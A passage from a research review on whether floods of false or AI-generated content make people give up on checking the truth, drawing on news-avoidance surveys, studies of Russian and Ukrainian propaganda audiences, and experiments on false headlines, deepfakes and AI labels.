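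Even the surviving claim has little to do with checking. Qiu and colleagues assume that users can judge quality without effort, though with some error, so their simulated users never have to decide whether to check. Good posts lose out because many users never see them. "Quality" could mean beauty or originality as easily as truth. Scientific American's *Information Overload Helps Fake News Spread, and Social Media Knows It*, an account of the group's research, goes further and concludes that people who can't view everything inevitably share things that are partly or completely untrue.

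In the model, nothing goes viral when μ is high, because new posts displace old ones before they can spread. A flood of synthetic posts would then weaken the advantage of good content, but also make it harder for any single hoax to reach millions of people.

### What people lose by avoiding the news

Research on news avoidance supports the strong claim only if avoiders also care less about what is true, or check less of what they still rely on. Many seem to be protecting themselves. Nic Newman, the Reuters survey's lead author until 2025, says in Ara's *The information disconnection is triggered* that some people ration bad news because each story feels worse than the last. According to Afromedia Network's *News Avoidance, News Fatigue*, Renee Barnes, Shangyuan Wu and Melissa Innes presented a similar view at a 2026 conference, describing avoidance as "contextual boundary-setting", a way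 to manage emotional strain, overload and doubts about trust.

Avoiding the news may help people cope. *News Avoidance during the Covid-19 Crisis*, which draws on two Dutch panel surveys from April to June 2020, found that negative feelings about the news explained the rise in avoidance, and that people who avoided the news felt better for it. A person who reads only one bulletin a day may have more attention left to check a rumour about their own hospital.

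That defence fits some people better than others. The Reuters Institute distinguishes consistent avoiders, who tend to have little interest in news and less education, from people who avoid news only at certain times or on certain topics. de Bruin, Espeland and colleagues (2025), in *From intentional avoidance to estrangement?*, likewise distinguish avoiding news on purpose from using little of it. Someone who never followed the news has not necessarily given up on it, and someone who now skips war coverage may still follow news about local schools.

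Avoiding news can still leave people knowing less. In *News Use, Political Knowledge, and Misperceptions in 18 Countries*, Van Aelst, Gehle and colleagues (2026) found that people who use traditional news media, especially public broadcasters, generally know more about politics. People who get news from social media and messaging apps typically know less and hold more false beliefs. These are survey associations, and people who already know a lot about politics may simply prefer public broadcasters. If the news itself does affect what people know, the effect of avoidance depends on which sources people avoid. People who stop following all news become uninformed, while those who give up the broadcaster but keep scrolling social media still see many doubtful claims and lose a good place to check them.

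Most of this research measures how overloaded people feel, not how much information they receive. A direct test would randomly assign people to receive 20 items or 200, let everyone open sources or search, and record how many items each person checked.

### Overload from synthetic content

None of these surveys isolated overload caused by synthetic content. Gurr and Metag's respondents were tired of Brexit, and the Dutch respondents were distressed by the pandemic, in both cases years before ChatGPT was released. The Reuters Institute suggests that AI could add to overload and avoidance, but bases this on people's expectations. In its 2025 survey, those who thought AI would make news cheaper to produce outnumbered those who thought the opposite by 29 percentage points. The margin was 16 points for making news more up to date.

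Synthetic content may not tire people the way news does. Gurr and Metag describe fatigue as a reaction to too much coverage of one issue, whereas AI-made posts can be about anything. A feed full of invented animals and recipes might crowd out the news without making anyone tired of it, and a survey about news fatigue could fail to measure this.

AI can also reduce the load. In the Reuters survey, 27% of respondents were interested in AI summaries of news articles, the most popular of the eight uses covered. By Simon's rule, a system that turns 20 articles into one paragraph saves attention as long as people read the paragraph instead of the articles and do not have to check it against all 20.

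## Propaganda and cynicism in Russia and Ukraine

Overload makes checking harder for people who still want to know what is true. Propaganda might do more damage by convincing them that no source would tell them the truth. Russia is the usual example, because its government was aiming a lot of false and contradictory news at Russians and Ukrainians long before generative AI. If a flood of falsehood makes people stop trying to find out what is true, studies of these two audiences should show it.

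The journalist Peter Pomerantsev, who had worked in Moscow television, popularised the idea that the Kremlin's media succeed by convincing viewers that everyone lies, even if viewers believe no particular story, in his book *Nothing Is True and Everything Is Possible* (2014). On this view, people who think everyone lies have no reason to prefer an opposition politician or a foreign broadcaster to the government. After a missile brought down a Malaysian airliner over eastern Ukraine in July 2014, Russian outlets variously blamed a Ukrainian fighter jet, a Ukrainian missile battery and a bungled attempt to kill Vladimir Putin. A viewer who believed none of these accounts might still decide that nobody would ever know what had happened.

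In 2016 Christopher Paul and Miriam Matthews of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, called this method the "firehose of falsehood". They described a high volume of messages, sent quickly and repeatedly across many channels, with little regard for truth or consistency. They spend much of their paper arguing that the firehose persuades people, because hearing a claim often or from several sources makes it more believable. Writers often cite the paper in support of the cynicism thesis, even though persuasion would leave Russians with false beliefs rather than the blanket distrust that Pomerantsev's account implies.

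### Causes other than propaganda

Even if Russians are unusually cynical, propaganda may not be the reason. Paul Shields's article "Killing Politics Softly" (2021) deals with unconvincing propaganda and political cynicism in Russia, but elsewhere he gives most weight to older experiences. In *Russia's spiral of cynicism* (2021), he describes a research trip on which people distrusted the petrol in their cars, the milk in the shops and their neighbours. Contradictory television news can hardly explain why people distrust everyday goods such as milk.

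Some of this attitude dates from the late Soviet period. Drawing on the anthropologist Alexei Yurchak, Shields describes students who carried official placards on marches without knowing or caring what was written on them. They also avoided dissidents, because dissidents seemed to take a meaningless ideology as seriously as the state did. Shields thinks the 1990s mattered at least as much. Hyperinflation destroyed livelihoods, a quarter of the population fell below the official poverty line, and male life expectancy dropped below 60. People who had hoped for democracy were disappointed, and many came to see staying out of politics as a sign of competence.

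A person may also lose interest in political truth because they can do nothing with it. As Shields puts it, why get involved if politics is all the same and nothing ever changes? This differs from thinking that the truth is impossible to find, since someone might be sure that an election was rigged and still see no point in reading about it. Powerlessness gives people less to gain from checking, much as repression does in Horz's model. Repression also gives people a reason to tell an interviewer that they have no opinion.

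These causes are hard to separate because the same people have lived through all of them, though the order of events helps a little. If cynicism was already common in the 1990s, the contradictory propaganda of the 2010s could have sustained or deepened it but could not have created it.

### Viewers who distrust the channel and believe the story

Early research on Russian audiences was fairly hopeful, describing viewers who were closer to skeptics than to cynics. In studies published in 2005 and 2008, the political scientist Ellen Mickiewicz found that Russian television viewers could not rely on the reputation of news organisations, so they compared reports with their own experience and looked for signs that someone was trying to manipulate them. She concluded that these habits helped them identify bias.

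Alyukov (2023), in *Harnessing Distrust*, tested whether such habits protect people. The study used eight focus groups with 56 participants in total, four groups in St Petersburg in 2016 and four in Moscow in 2017. Each group spent about two and a half hours watching and discussing three reports from Channel One, the most watched Russian channel. One report showed police breaking up a protest in Kyiv in 2013. The other two covered events in eastern Ukraine in 2014: a Russian-backed referendum, and fighting between pro-Russian forces and the Ukrainian National Guard.

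Alyukov and a second researcher coded the discussions for the rules of thumb that participants used to judge credibility. Some trusted a report because it came from a state channel or sounded professional (the authority rule). Some trusted it because the people in it seemed to be ordinary citizens with no political aims (the authenticity rule). Others rejected it because dramatic music, a constantly repeated phrase or something similar made them suspect an attempt to change their minds. This suspicion was the most common of the three, so distrust of state television was widespread.

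Despite that distrust, participants still believed some individual stories. When they drew on their own experience, they were less likely to use the authority rule but more likely to use the authenticity rule. One man believed the report on protesters in eastern Ukraine because they wanted better pay and social guarantees, as he did, and so did not seem political to him. Channel One had presented the conflict this way, as ordinary people against scheming politicians in Kyiv, which gave viewers who despised politics an extra reason to believe it. Many such viewers would have told a survey that they did not trust state television, but a quiz about events in Ukraine might have shown that they believed its account anyway.

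Participants also drew opposite conclusions from the same evidence. A critic of the government took the tears of shelling survivors as a sign that the editors wanted to make viewers cry. A government supporter took the tears as proof that the speakers were sincere. Both thought they were judging the report critically, and their politics predicted which conclusion they drew.

The cynicism thesis fits the study's apathetic participants better. Alyukov classified 26 participants as apathetic, 16 as supporters of the regime and 5 as opponents. The apathetic participants criticised both the government and the opposition, and regarded all media as manipulative and politics as beyond ordinary people's understanding. One woman, originally from Kharkiv in Ukraine, often visited relatives there and heard one account from Russian media and another from people in Ukraine. She told the group, "I don't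 know what the truth is, and what propaganda is anymore." She was still checking, by listening to people who knew, but this had left her more confused.

Her confusion does not show that propaganda caused apathy across Russia. The 56 focus-group participants cannot represent a country, and agreement between the two coders was only moderate (0.68, where researchers usually want 0.8). The study also concerns how people judge a report they have just watched, so it is weak evidence of how often they check one at home. Many people were probably no longer following the subject. Alyukov cites a poll by the Levada Center, a Russian polling organisation, in which two-thirds of Russians paid little attention to news about Ukraine after 2015, and attributes this to continuous coverage. This resembles the Swiss fatigue with Brexit, which did not depend on lies.

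In Ukraine, rival accounts competed more openly. Joanna Szostek's *Nothing is true?* (2018) examined how Ukrainians judged the credibility of news. According to Alyukov, it found that people who trusted no outlet relied on general rules, such as looking for inconsistency and an intention to persuade. A related project by Szostek and Ben O'Loughlin in the Odesa region found few people who heard only one side. *A Ukrainian outlook on Western and Russian narratives*, a summary from the European Union's research service CORDIS, reports that most participants who supported Russia's account followed both pro-Russian and pro-Kyiv news and did not really trust either.

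These people still had firm opinions. They accepted whichever account fitted their own experience, their priorities and what trusted acquaintances told them. Some didn't dispute the Ukrainian government's facts but objected that it talked about Russia to shift blame from its own failings. People who distrust every outlet evidently still form beliefs, but they draw them from other sources, such as acquaintances, who may be more or less reliable than a newspaper.

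### Many Russians trust state media

The political scientist Anton Shirikov disputes the assumption that Russians see through propaganda. His memo for the academic network PONARS Eurasia, *Filtering the News* (2024), reports the results of an online survey in the summer of 2020 that asked Russians to judge whether 50 headlines were true or false. Participants believed 55% of true stories and 33% of false ones. In large studies in the United States and in a group of 16 countries, the figures were 57–60% and 30–32%.

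The signal detection formulas convert these averages into rough estimates of discernment (d′) and response bias (c). A positive c means a tendency to answer "false".

| | True stories believed | False stories believed | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia, 2020 | 55% | 33% | 0.57 | 0.16 |
| Other countries | 57–60% | 30–32% | 0.64–0.78 | 0.11–0.17 |

Russians' c, a measure of the tendency to judge headlines false, is about the same as other people's. It should be well above theirs if years of contradictory propaganda had taught Russians to doubt everything. Their discernment is a little lower, but the studies used different headlines, which may explain such a small difference.

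The sample may underrepresent cynical people, because Shirikov advertised the survey as a quiz to test how well people recognise fake news. Someone who has given up on the truth is unlikely to take such a quiz. *How Propaganda Works* (Shirikov, 2022), a dissertation that also covers a 2019 version of the quiz, reports average accuracy of 51% and calls this only slightly better than a random guess. The later memo describes Russians' ability to detect falsehoods as "quite average", relative to people in other countries rather than to guessing.

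Participants' politics affected what they believed much more than general doubt did. Putin's supporters and critics judged neutral stories very similarly, but supporters believed 41% of false propaganda stories and critics 31%. Supporters were also far less likely to believe true stories that reflected badly on the government. About 74% of supporters believed a false headline saying that California had banned the words "husband" and "wife", but only about 15% believed the true story that Putin had signed a law giving himself lifetime immunity from prosecution. General distrust would have lowered their belief in the propaganda as well.

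Shirikov explains this with what he calls affirmation propaganda. Most Russians already support Putin, so state media gain little by converting or confusing them. They can keep viewers by telling them what they already think and like to hear, and viewers come to see state media as being on their side. Shirikov's *Propaganda That Sells* reports an experiment with over 22,000 participants that randomly varied the outlet named as a story's source. Putin's supporters were 2 to 3 percentage points more likely to believe a story when it was attributed to a state outlet rather than an independent one. The advantage disappeared when the story criticised the government. The effect is small, and the evidence that it depends on the kind of story is not conclusive, but both results are easier to explain if viewers want agreement from state media than if they believe nothing.

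Many supporters trusted state media even though they recognized its bias. In another of Shirikov's surveys, 58% of supporters said that Channel One was not independent of the authorities. Of those, 89% considered its coverage mostly accurate, so about half of all supporters held both views. Unlike cynics, they did not assume that a channel serving the government must be lying, perhaps because they thought the government was right.

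One of Shirikov's comparisons does look more like cynicism. Among supporters who considered Channel One accurate, 5.4% trusted at least one independent outlet. Among supporters who said it often published false information, the figure was only slightly higher, at 6.6%, although almost 60% of supporters knew of at least one independent outlet. Those who doubted Channel One may have thought that all outlets lie, or they may have disliked the politics of the independent ones. Comments in a later survey suggest that politics was at least part of the reason. Participants mostly suspected the motives of one side. They dismissed Echo of Moscow, a liberal radio station, as biased and repeatedly caught lying, but described state news agencies as "authoritative" and "vetted".

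Evidence from other countries also fits poorly with the cynicism thesis. Alyukov, citing a study of 44 countries, describes distrust of the media as a general feature of authoritarian regimes. But Shirikov's dissertation analyses international surveys and finds that trust in the press and television is higher on average in autocracies, despite the manipulation. People in autocracies may report more trust than they feel because they are afraid. The averages also hide large political divisions, since trust depends more on support for the ruling party in autocracies than in democracies. Still, this pattern would be surprising if propaganda reliably made people disbelieve everything.

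Part of the disagreement between Alyukov and Shirikov probably comes from their methods. In a group discussion, saying that television lies makes a person look sophisticated, and Alyukov acknowledges that people may profess skepticism because others admire it. In a survey, people have to say whether a particular headline is true. General distrust can coexist with belief in particular stories, as it did in Alyukov's focus groups.

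### When a check confirms a falsehood

In early 2022 Shirikov asked participants to judge 33 messages and explain their answers, with a cash bonus for correct answers. Participants often said they believed a story because they had heard it before or had found similar reports by searching online. Those who relied on this kind of outside confirmation believed false stories more often.

This is an association, and people already inclined to believe a story may search in a way that confirms it. Web searches have also raised belief in false news in freer countries. But Shirikov's explanation is plausible. State outlets repeat one another, so someone who checks a false story in good faith finds it on several sites, which makes it seem more credible. True stories that embarrass the government rarely get much visibility, so a search turns up little to support them and they seem less credible.

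It is a mistake to count outlets as if each had investigated the claim separately. Suppose an outlet that does its own reporting runs a true claim 80% of the time and a false one 20% of the time. By Bayes' rule, one such report multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 4, and three independent reports multiply them by 64. A reader who starts from an even chance and finds the claim on three sites should put the probability that it is true at about 98% if the sites reported independently, but at only 80% if two of them copied the third.

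| How the three outlets choose what to run | Odds multiplied by | Chance that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| Each does its own reporting | 64 | 98% |
| Two copy whatever the first one runs | 4 | 80% |
| All run what the government supplies, true or false | 1 | 50% |

The search results look the same in every row. A reader who assumes the first row when the third applies becomes almost certain of something without having learned anything about it.

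Kuhle's model of checking allows for checks that miss fakes, but it assumes that a true item always passes. Under state control, a true item might fail. Suppose acting on a true report gains 10, acting on a false one loses 10, and a critical report has a 60% chance of being true. Trusting it is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. Suppose also that a search catches 90% of false critical reports but confirms only 20% of true ones. Searching first and acting only on confirmed reports is worth 0.6 × 0.2 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.8 on average, even if the search takes no effort, so the reader would do better to trust the report without checking it.

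People can also fall into this trap when they check with other people instead of media outlets. Alyukov cites another study by Szostek, of Russian audiences in 2014, in which the official account of Ukraine persuaded even people who preferred alternative sources. They trusted apparent eyewitnesses on blogs and forums more than official media, but state television had influenced what those eyewitnesses wrote, so their posts were not independent of the official account.

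After the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, many Russians could get better information from relatives living under bombardment, but some refused to believe them. Loyalty to their country seems to explain this refusal better than a shortage of time, state control of the press, or a general belief that nobody can know anything. Calling a cousin in Kyiv takes little effort and does not depend on Russian editors, and many of those who refused to believe their relatives were confident that their army could not have bombed civilians. Shirikov draws a similar conclusion from his surveys and doubts that more accurate information would change many minds.

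### Noticing bias without turning away

If cynicism spreads when people recognise manipulation, teaching Russians to notice it should make them distrust news in general. In *Can Russians Learn to Recognize Propaganda?* (2024), another memo for PONARS Eurasia, Shirikov and Georgiy Syunyaev describe an experiment from autumn 2023 that comes close to testing this. The researchers asked over 2,000 Russians to analyse news clips, for example by counting how often a report showed Russia or other countries in a good light. They chose this method because telling people that their television was biased might have looked like foreign interference.

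Some participants analysed clips from Kultura, a state arts channel. A second group also analysed clips from Rossiya-1, the main state news channel, and a third compared Rossiya-1 with RTVI, a private channel with more balanced coverage. The 16 tasks were spread over several weeks, and the final survey came two weeks after the last task.

Participants noticed that Rossiya-1 favoured the government and remembered this weeks later, but they did not become more skeptical of the channel. Among those who had analysed it, 77–78% watched it for news, compared with 72% of those who had not. People who had also analysed RTVI came to see it as less biased and more independent, and 23% of them used it for news, compared with 9% in the other two groups. Seeing one channel's slant therefore did not discredit the other, and it seems to have increased people's interest in news, including news from a better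 source.

*Still Watching, Less Persuaded*, apparently an academic account of the same experiment, reports results for 1,176 participants. Both kinds of exercise reduced support for the government without reducing trust in state media or the time participants spent following it. The effects occurred mainly among people already skeptical of the government. Shirikov and Syunyaev likewise report that Putin's supporters noticed the bias as clearly as his critics did and kept watching the same programmes.

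The exercise made participants look at slant, but the cynicism thesis is about lies that contradict each other. A person could accept that every channel takes a side and still rely on each for basic facts. A closer test would show people several incompatible official accounts of one event, like those given after the airliner crash, and record whether they look for a better one.

### Audiences in wartime

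An experiment with 2,949 Russians, also from autumn 2023, came closer to that. In *It's not that simple, we don't know the whole truth*, Zavadskaya and Alyukov (2026) studied "pseudo fact checking", in which a government copies the style of independent fact-checkers to dismiss inconvenient news as fake. They illustrate its effect with a pensioner who brought up the killing of civilians in the Ukrainian town of Bucha during an interview. He mispronounced the town's name and showed no interest in the details, but said that the evidence was obviously staged and that he could "spot fakes easily". He had learned the language of fact-checking from pro-government channels and used it to avoid checking the evidence. Governments benefit when audiences help them dismiss real evidence as fake, an effect known as the liar's dividend.

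Participants in the experiment read a social media post about a Russian missile attack or about inflation, written from either a pro-government or an opposition point of view. Some also read a second post that called the first one fake, which made the first less credible to them. This effect was about twice as large when a pro-government channel called a report of the missile attack fake as in the other versions. General trust in the media did not change.

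The second post also increased agreement that the war was too complicated to say who was to blame, by an average of 0.15 points on a scale from −2 to 2. Only critics of the government showed this increase, which reached 0.36 points among people critical of Putin. Undecided people did not react, as they should have if contradictory claims merely confused people. Zavadskaya and Alyukov suggest, tentatively, that critics welcomed the uncertainty. Blaming the government is dangerous and uncomfortable in Russia, and doubt about the facts gives people an excuse not to do it. Opposition posts that debunked pro-government news seemed to have a similar effect, so honest fact-checking might also give people that excuse. However, neither of the two war-related debunking posts had a statistically significant effect by itself.

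This is the best evidence here for a version of Pomerantsev's argument, that contradiction can make people withhold judgement without convincing them of anything. But the people it affected had something to fear from reaching a conclusion, and they still trusted the media as much as before. The researchers measured what participants were willing to say about blame and did not observe whether they looked for further information.

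War may produce distrust even without a particular government's propaganda. *War of Words* (2025), a study of how soldiers follow the news, draws on interviews with combatants on both sides. It reports that a significant proportion showed strong conspiratorial thinking and "epistemic mistrust", a tendency to treat what others say as unreliable or ill-intentioned. Russian state television cannot fully explain this if Ukrainian soldiers, who mostly follow different media, think the same way. Soldiers have reason to be suspicious, since both armies try to deceive the enemy and conceal their own losses.

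Among Ukrainian civilians, long exposure to fakes has not produced the helplessness that the strong claim predicts. In a survey covered in The Kyiv Independent's *Telegram dominates and TikTok grows in news consumption in Ukraine*, 75% of respondents thought they could tell fake news from real news, but only 6% correctly identified every example of disinformation. That is a severe test, since someone with a 60% chance of recognising each of five fakes would catch them all only 8% of the time. Even so, many of the 75% were probably overconfident. Overconfident people may check too little because they think they already know what is true, rather than because they feel helpless.

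Some Ukrainians have settled into routines instead. *Under the Fire of Disinformation* describes interviews with high-school teachers and students living near the front line in eastern Ukraine, before the full-scale invasion. Many were used to fake news. Some ignored it, and some relied on official websites. The simple theory of checking predicts both responses. Someone who only counted the rumours they looked up might mistake either habit for apathy.

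It is less clear whether Ukrainians' trust in the media is rising or falling. The Kyiv Independent reports that it rose over the year before the survey, and that social media users more often sought news from the accounts of official media. CEPA, an American policy institute, reports that trust in Russian media has collapsed in Ukraine but that distrust of domestic sources has also grown. The two reports may cover different periods or different outlets. CEPA adds that a government that controls information in wartime to keep out Russian falsehoods may lose the public's trust, which makes things difficult for Ukrainian media. Ukrainians who distrust domestic media for that reason would be reacting to their own government's control over the news, and only indirectly to Russian fakes.

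### How far the comparison with synthetic content goes

Re: Russia, a website that publishes analysis of Russian politics, describes authoritarian propaganda as a combination of disinformation, isolation and intimidation. In an open society, a flood of synthetic content supplies at most the disinformation. Independent media remain available, and people can usually say what they think without risking prison. These conditions remove much of the motive that, Zavadskaya and Alyukov suggest, makes Putin's critics reluctant to blame anyone.

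Synthetic content has no single sponsor, which also changes what a search turns up. Russian outlets confirm one another's falsehoods because they answer to the same government, which also keeps contrary reports out of view. People who make synthetic content have many aims, and they cannot remove a newspaper's correction from the web. Their falsehoods could still appear to confirm one another if dozens of AI-written sites rework one invented story, because a reader could mistake the copies for independent reports. This danger is greatest for readers who count results and ignore where they come from.

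Affirmation could carry over more easily, because it doesn't require a government. The owner of a page that earns money from clicks can tell visitors whatever they already believe, and AI makes it cheap to run a page for each side. If Shirikov is right about why supporters trust state media, people will probably believe more falsehoods that suit them and dismiss more unwelcome truths. They would still care what is true, but they would be selectively suspicious.

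Stakes probably matter in both settings. Shirikov cites research showing that Russians examine propaganda more carefully when it concerns the economy, which they can compare with their own wages and shopping bills. Zavadskaya and Alyukov found no clear overall difference between posts about inflation and posts about the war, perhaps because inflation had itself become a political subject by 2023. Most of these studies were about national politics, where a single citizen gains little from knowing the truth, especially in Russia. None followed people who needed to know whether a local road was flooded or a medicine was safe.

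## Experiments on distrust: does seeing fakes make people doubt everything?

Russians and Ukrainians had many reasons for distrust besides false news, including poverty, repression and war. Experiments can separate the effect of fakes from these. Researchers randomly choose who sees or hears more about fakes, so any later difference in distrust between the groups must come from the treatment or from chance. But the treatment is brief, often a few minutes, whereas the strong claim is about years of exposure.

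As AI-generated campaign ads spread before the American midterm elections, *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (Walker, 2026) reported that experts worried voters would fall for fakes and also start doubting what is real.

### More false headlines, less trust

*Exposure to Higher Rates of False News Erodes Media Trust* (Altay, Lyons and Modirrousta-Galian, 2024) came closest to testing saturation directly. In two online experiments, 2,735 Americans each rated the accuracy of about 18 headlines. The share of false headlines was 17%, 33%, 50%, 66% or 83%, depending on the group.

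People who saw a higher share of false headlines trusted the news less, but they did not rate individual headlines as less accurate. They were no better or worse at telling true headlines from false ones, but became more overconfident in their ability to do so. The strong claim predicts that they would lose confidence. Overconfidence could also reduce checking, as it may in Ukraine, but reassuring people that they can spot fakes would make them more overconfident.

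In a 2023 preprint of the same study, Altay and colleagues reported that a higher share of false headlines also made people more skeptical. Participants were already more likely to mistake true news for false than false news for true, and seeing more false headlines strengthened this tendency. But in the published abstract, they report no effect on perceived accuracy. Both versions have the same number of participants and the same five shares of false headlines, so the change probably came from a new analysis, not new data. If the effect depends on how researchers analyse the data, it is probably small at best.

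Trust in the news can fall without changing how people judge headlines. People asked whether they trust the news have to sum up a vague category, and a dozen dubious headlines could easily lower their opinion of it, whereas people asked about a headline focus on that headline. Participants in Alyukov's Russian focus groups similarly distrusted Channel One but believed some of its stories. In *Distrusting minds, skeptical judgments?*, Bertram, Lalot and colleagues found no evidence that a person's general readiness to trust others affects whether they judge statements to be true.

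Participants might have been wiser to change their judgements. If a somewhat plausible headline is of a kind twice as common among true stories as among false ones, then by Bayes' rule the chance that it is true depends heavily on the share of stories in the feed that are true.

| False headlines out of 18 | Chance that the plausible headline is true |
|---|---|
| 3 | 91% |
| 6 | 80% |
| 9 | 67% |
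| 12 | 50% |
| 15 | 29% |

A reader who knew these shares should accept the headline in the first feed and reject it in the last.

Other experiments found that people do adjust in this way. In *Adaptive Intuitions Shape Susceptibility to Misinformation*, participants viewed feeds made up mostly of true or mostly of false headlines. They made more errors, and made them faster, on whichever type was rarer. In a model of their decisions, this pattern came from quick first impressions that worked like the prior odds in Bayes' rule. In *From Truth-Oriented to False-Oriented Judgments* (2026), 499 people judged health and science claims. Those who saw a run of false claims were more likely to call later claims false than those who saw a balanced mix, and their judgements were also more accurate.

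It is unclear why participants in Altay and colleagues' study did not adjust. They may not have noticed how many of the headlines were false, or they may have found each headline easy enough to judge that their expectations made little difference.

Learning to expect fakes in one place becomes harmful if people carry that expectation elsewhere. *Adaptive Intuitions Shape Susceptibility to Misinformation* reports that learned expectations persisted to some extent. Someone who has learned to expect fakes on a video app might therefore also doubt accurate reports on a broadcaster's website. People who still care about the truth could come to distrust everything in this way, though spending time on the broadcaster's website should gradually correct this.

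### People already lean towards disbelief

Most experiments on false news ask people to rate a list of true and false headlines, without varying how much false news they see. The combined results of these experiments show how doubtful people are before any treatment. Pfänder and Altay, in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, combined 303 results from 67 articles, covering 194,438 participants in 40 countries. On average, participants rated true news as 1.12 standard deviations more accurate than false news, which is a large difference. They rated true news as more accurate in all but five of the results.

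Pfänder and Altay also compared people's errors on true and false news. On a scale from 0 (false) to 1 (true), participants rated true stories 0.60 and false stories 0.36 on average, so they were off by 0.40 on true news and 0.36 on false news. In the full analysis, the error on true news was larger by 0.32 standard deviations, a small lean towards disbelief that about a third of the results did not show.

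This need not contradict Levine's truth-default theory, because asking people whether a headline is accurate prompts them to doubt it. The lean towards disbelief also varied with presentation, from 0.23 for headlines alone to 0.56 for headlines with a picture and introductory text, which look more like social media posts. People who scroll past the same posts at home, without being asked about accuracy, may doubt them much less.

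Synthetic content can explain little of this doubt. *Nature Human Behaviour* received the paper in October 2023, so most of the experiments probably took place before AI-made text and images were common.

Political loyalty had a much larger effect on what people doubted. Participants leaned towards disbelief by 0.58 when a story suited the other side, but showed no clear lean when it suited their own (−0.20, not statistically different from zero). General distrust would also have made them doubt the stories they liked. Their discernment was about the same for both kinds of story.

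Political loyalty also shaped responses to a deepfake in Sudan. In March 2024 an Israeli news presenter, Jonny Gould, shared an audio recording in which Sudan's military leader, General al-Burhan, supposedly discussed orders to attack civilians. An investigation found that AI had generated it. According to *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026), only 10.3% of the comments analysed mentioned the use of AI. People generally distrusted the post, but mostly because it conflicted with their political views. They would probably have distrusted a genuine recording too, so their rejection of this one is weak evidence that they can recognise fakes.

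### Hearing about fakes

People can also become more doubtful by hearing about fakes without encountering many. In an early experiment, the political communication researchers Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick (2020) showed 2,005 people in Britain versions of a deepfake of Barack Obama. Participants were more likely to be unsure about the video than to be deceived by it, and those who were unsure trusted news on social media less. However, they randomised which version people saw, not how uncertain they felt, so the link may arise because people who already distrusted social media were more inclined to feel unsure.

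Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022) found that alarming accounts of deepfakes made people more skeptical of both real and fake videos, according to Altay and Acerbi's (2023) summary.

An experiment by van der Meer, Hameleers and Ohme (2023), in *Can Fighting Misinformation Have a Negative Spillover Effect?*, compared the effects of seeing misinformation and hearing about it. In January 2022, 1,305 Americans each read one of the following:

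- a false article;
- the same article followed by a fact-check;
- a warning that misinformation is everywhere;
- a reassurance that misinformation is fairly rare;
- a piece about the restoration of a historical painting.

Everyone then rated the credibility of four true headlines from 0 to 100. People who had read the false article or the warning gave lower ratings than those who had read the piece about the painting. Neither the false article followed by a fact-check nor the reassurance had a significant effect.

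The false article may have made the headlines seem less credible because readers believed it, rather than because it made them distrustful. The effect came mainly from the half of the sample assigned to the topic of climate change. Their false article denied that human activity causes global warming, while the four headlines were consistent with it. The warning's effect is better evidence of distrust, because the warning did not contradict the headlines. But all four headlines were true, so the experiment could not show whether the warning also helped people reject false ones.

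Hoes, Aitken and colleagues tested fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation in *Prominent Misinformation Interventions Reduce Misperceptions but Increase Skepticism* (2024), with 6,127 participants in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. All three reduced belief in false claims, but they also increased distrust of genuine news, according to the University of Zurich's summary of the research, *Interventions against Misinformation also Increase Skepticism toward Reliable Sources*. They also tried alternatives, including one that explained political bias in reporting instead of dividing news into true and false, but these were not significantly better at improving discernment.

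It is less certain that fact-checks in particular cause distrust, since van der Meer and colleagues found no such effect. A fact-check of one article may remind people that fakes exist, but it also shows them that someone is checking.

Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes of Doubt*, tested what happens when people learn what generative AI can do. In November 2023 they randomly assigned 897 Canadian adults to three groups. One group watched a two-minute video showing how ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney could produce a fake news story saying Vladimir Putin had been convicted of war crimes. Another watched a similar video about making a poem and a picture of a car made of potatoes. The third watched no video. Everyone then saw four genuine news items and four false, AI-generated ones, and said whether each event had really happened.

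Most people who watched the Putin video said that it scared them and that they did not know "what to believe anymore", but viewers' odds of calling an item fake were only 1.16 times those of people who had watched no video. That is roughly the difference between calling 52% and 56% of items fake. Viewers were more doubtful of genuine items as well as false ones, and were no better at telling the two apart. The art video had a similar estimated effect (1.11 times the odds), but it was not statistically significant.

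The evidence for even this small effect is weak. The analysis seems to have treated more than 7,000 answers as independent, although each person gave eight. Tulin and colleagues also calculated each person's response bias, which averaged 0.07 without a video, 0.19 after the art video and 0.22 after the Putin video. Positive values here mean a lean towards "fake" (the paper uses the opposite sign). If the videos had no effect, differences at least this large would still arise about 12% of the time. So people who say after a frightening video that they no longer know what to believe may still judge news almost exactly as they did before.

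Warnings can also shift trust from one source to another. *How News Coverage of Misinformation Shapes Perceptions and Trust* (Thorson 2024) found that most news coverage of misinformation explicitly blames social media. In two experiments, this coverage made people trust news on social media less but print news more. This is the opposite of cynicism, and it fits Campante and colleagues' model of demand for trustworthy outlets.

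Headline experiments are poorly suited to finding shifts in which sources people trust. For example, van der Meer and colleagues removed the outlets' names from their headlines, so participants who had become warier of strangers and more trusting of newspapers could not apply that change when judging them. Still, in Pfänder and Altay's analysis, naming the source made no significant difference to how well people told true headlines from false ones, or to their tendency towards disbelief. People may say they trust print more without relying much on that trust when they judge a headline.

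### Labels that say AI made it

Many governments want labels on AI-made content, and the European Union and China have adopted labelling rules. These labels show how an article was made, not whether it is true. If readers treat the label as a warning, they may doubt accurate articles that carry it and put too much trust in false ones that don't.

Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, 2025) tested this in mid-2024 with 3,861 British adults, whom a survey company had recruited by randomly sampling addresses. They all read an article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC News page. For about half, the page ended with an "AI" icon and a sentence saying that ChatGPT had generated the report.

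The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale (about 4% of the scale's range). It also slightly reduced readers' interest in learning more about the policy, by 0.096 points on a four-point scale. It had no significant effect on support for the policy or on concern about misinformation in online news (−0.014 points on a five-point scale for concern), so there was no sign that doubt about the article spread to online news in general.

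Some participants had first read a short, neutral description of generative AI. The description alone did not change how accurate they thought the article was, but it reduced the effect of the label by 0.16 points. That implies a penalty of roughly 0.24 points without the description and 0.08 with it. Wang and colleagues suggest that the description made AI seem more normal, so the label was less surprising. At the time, 53% of those asked had heard little or nothing about generative AI or weren't sure. If unfamiliarity caused much of the penalty, the penalty has probably shrunk since.

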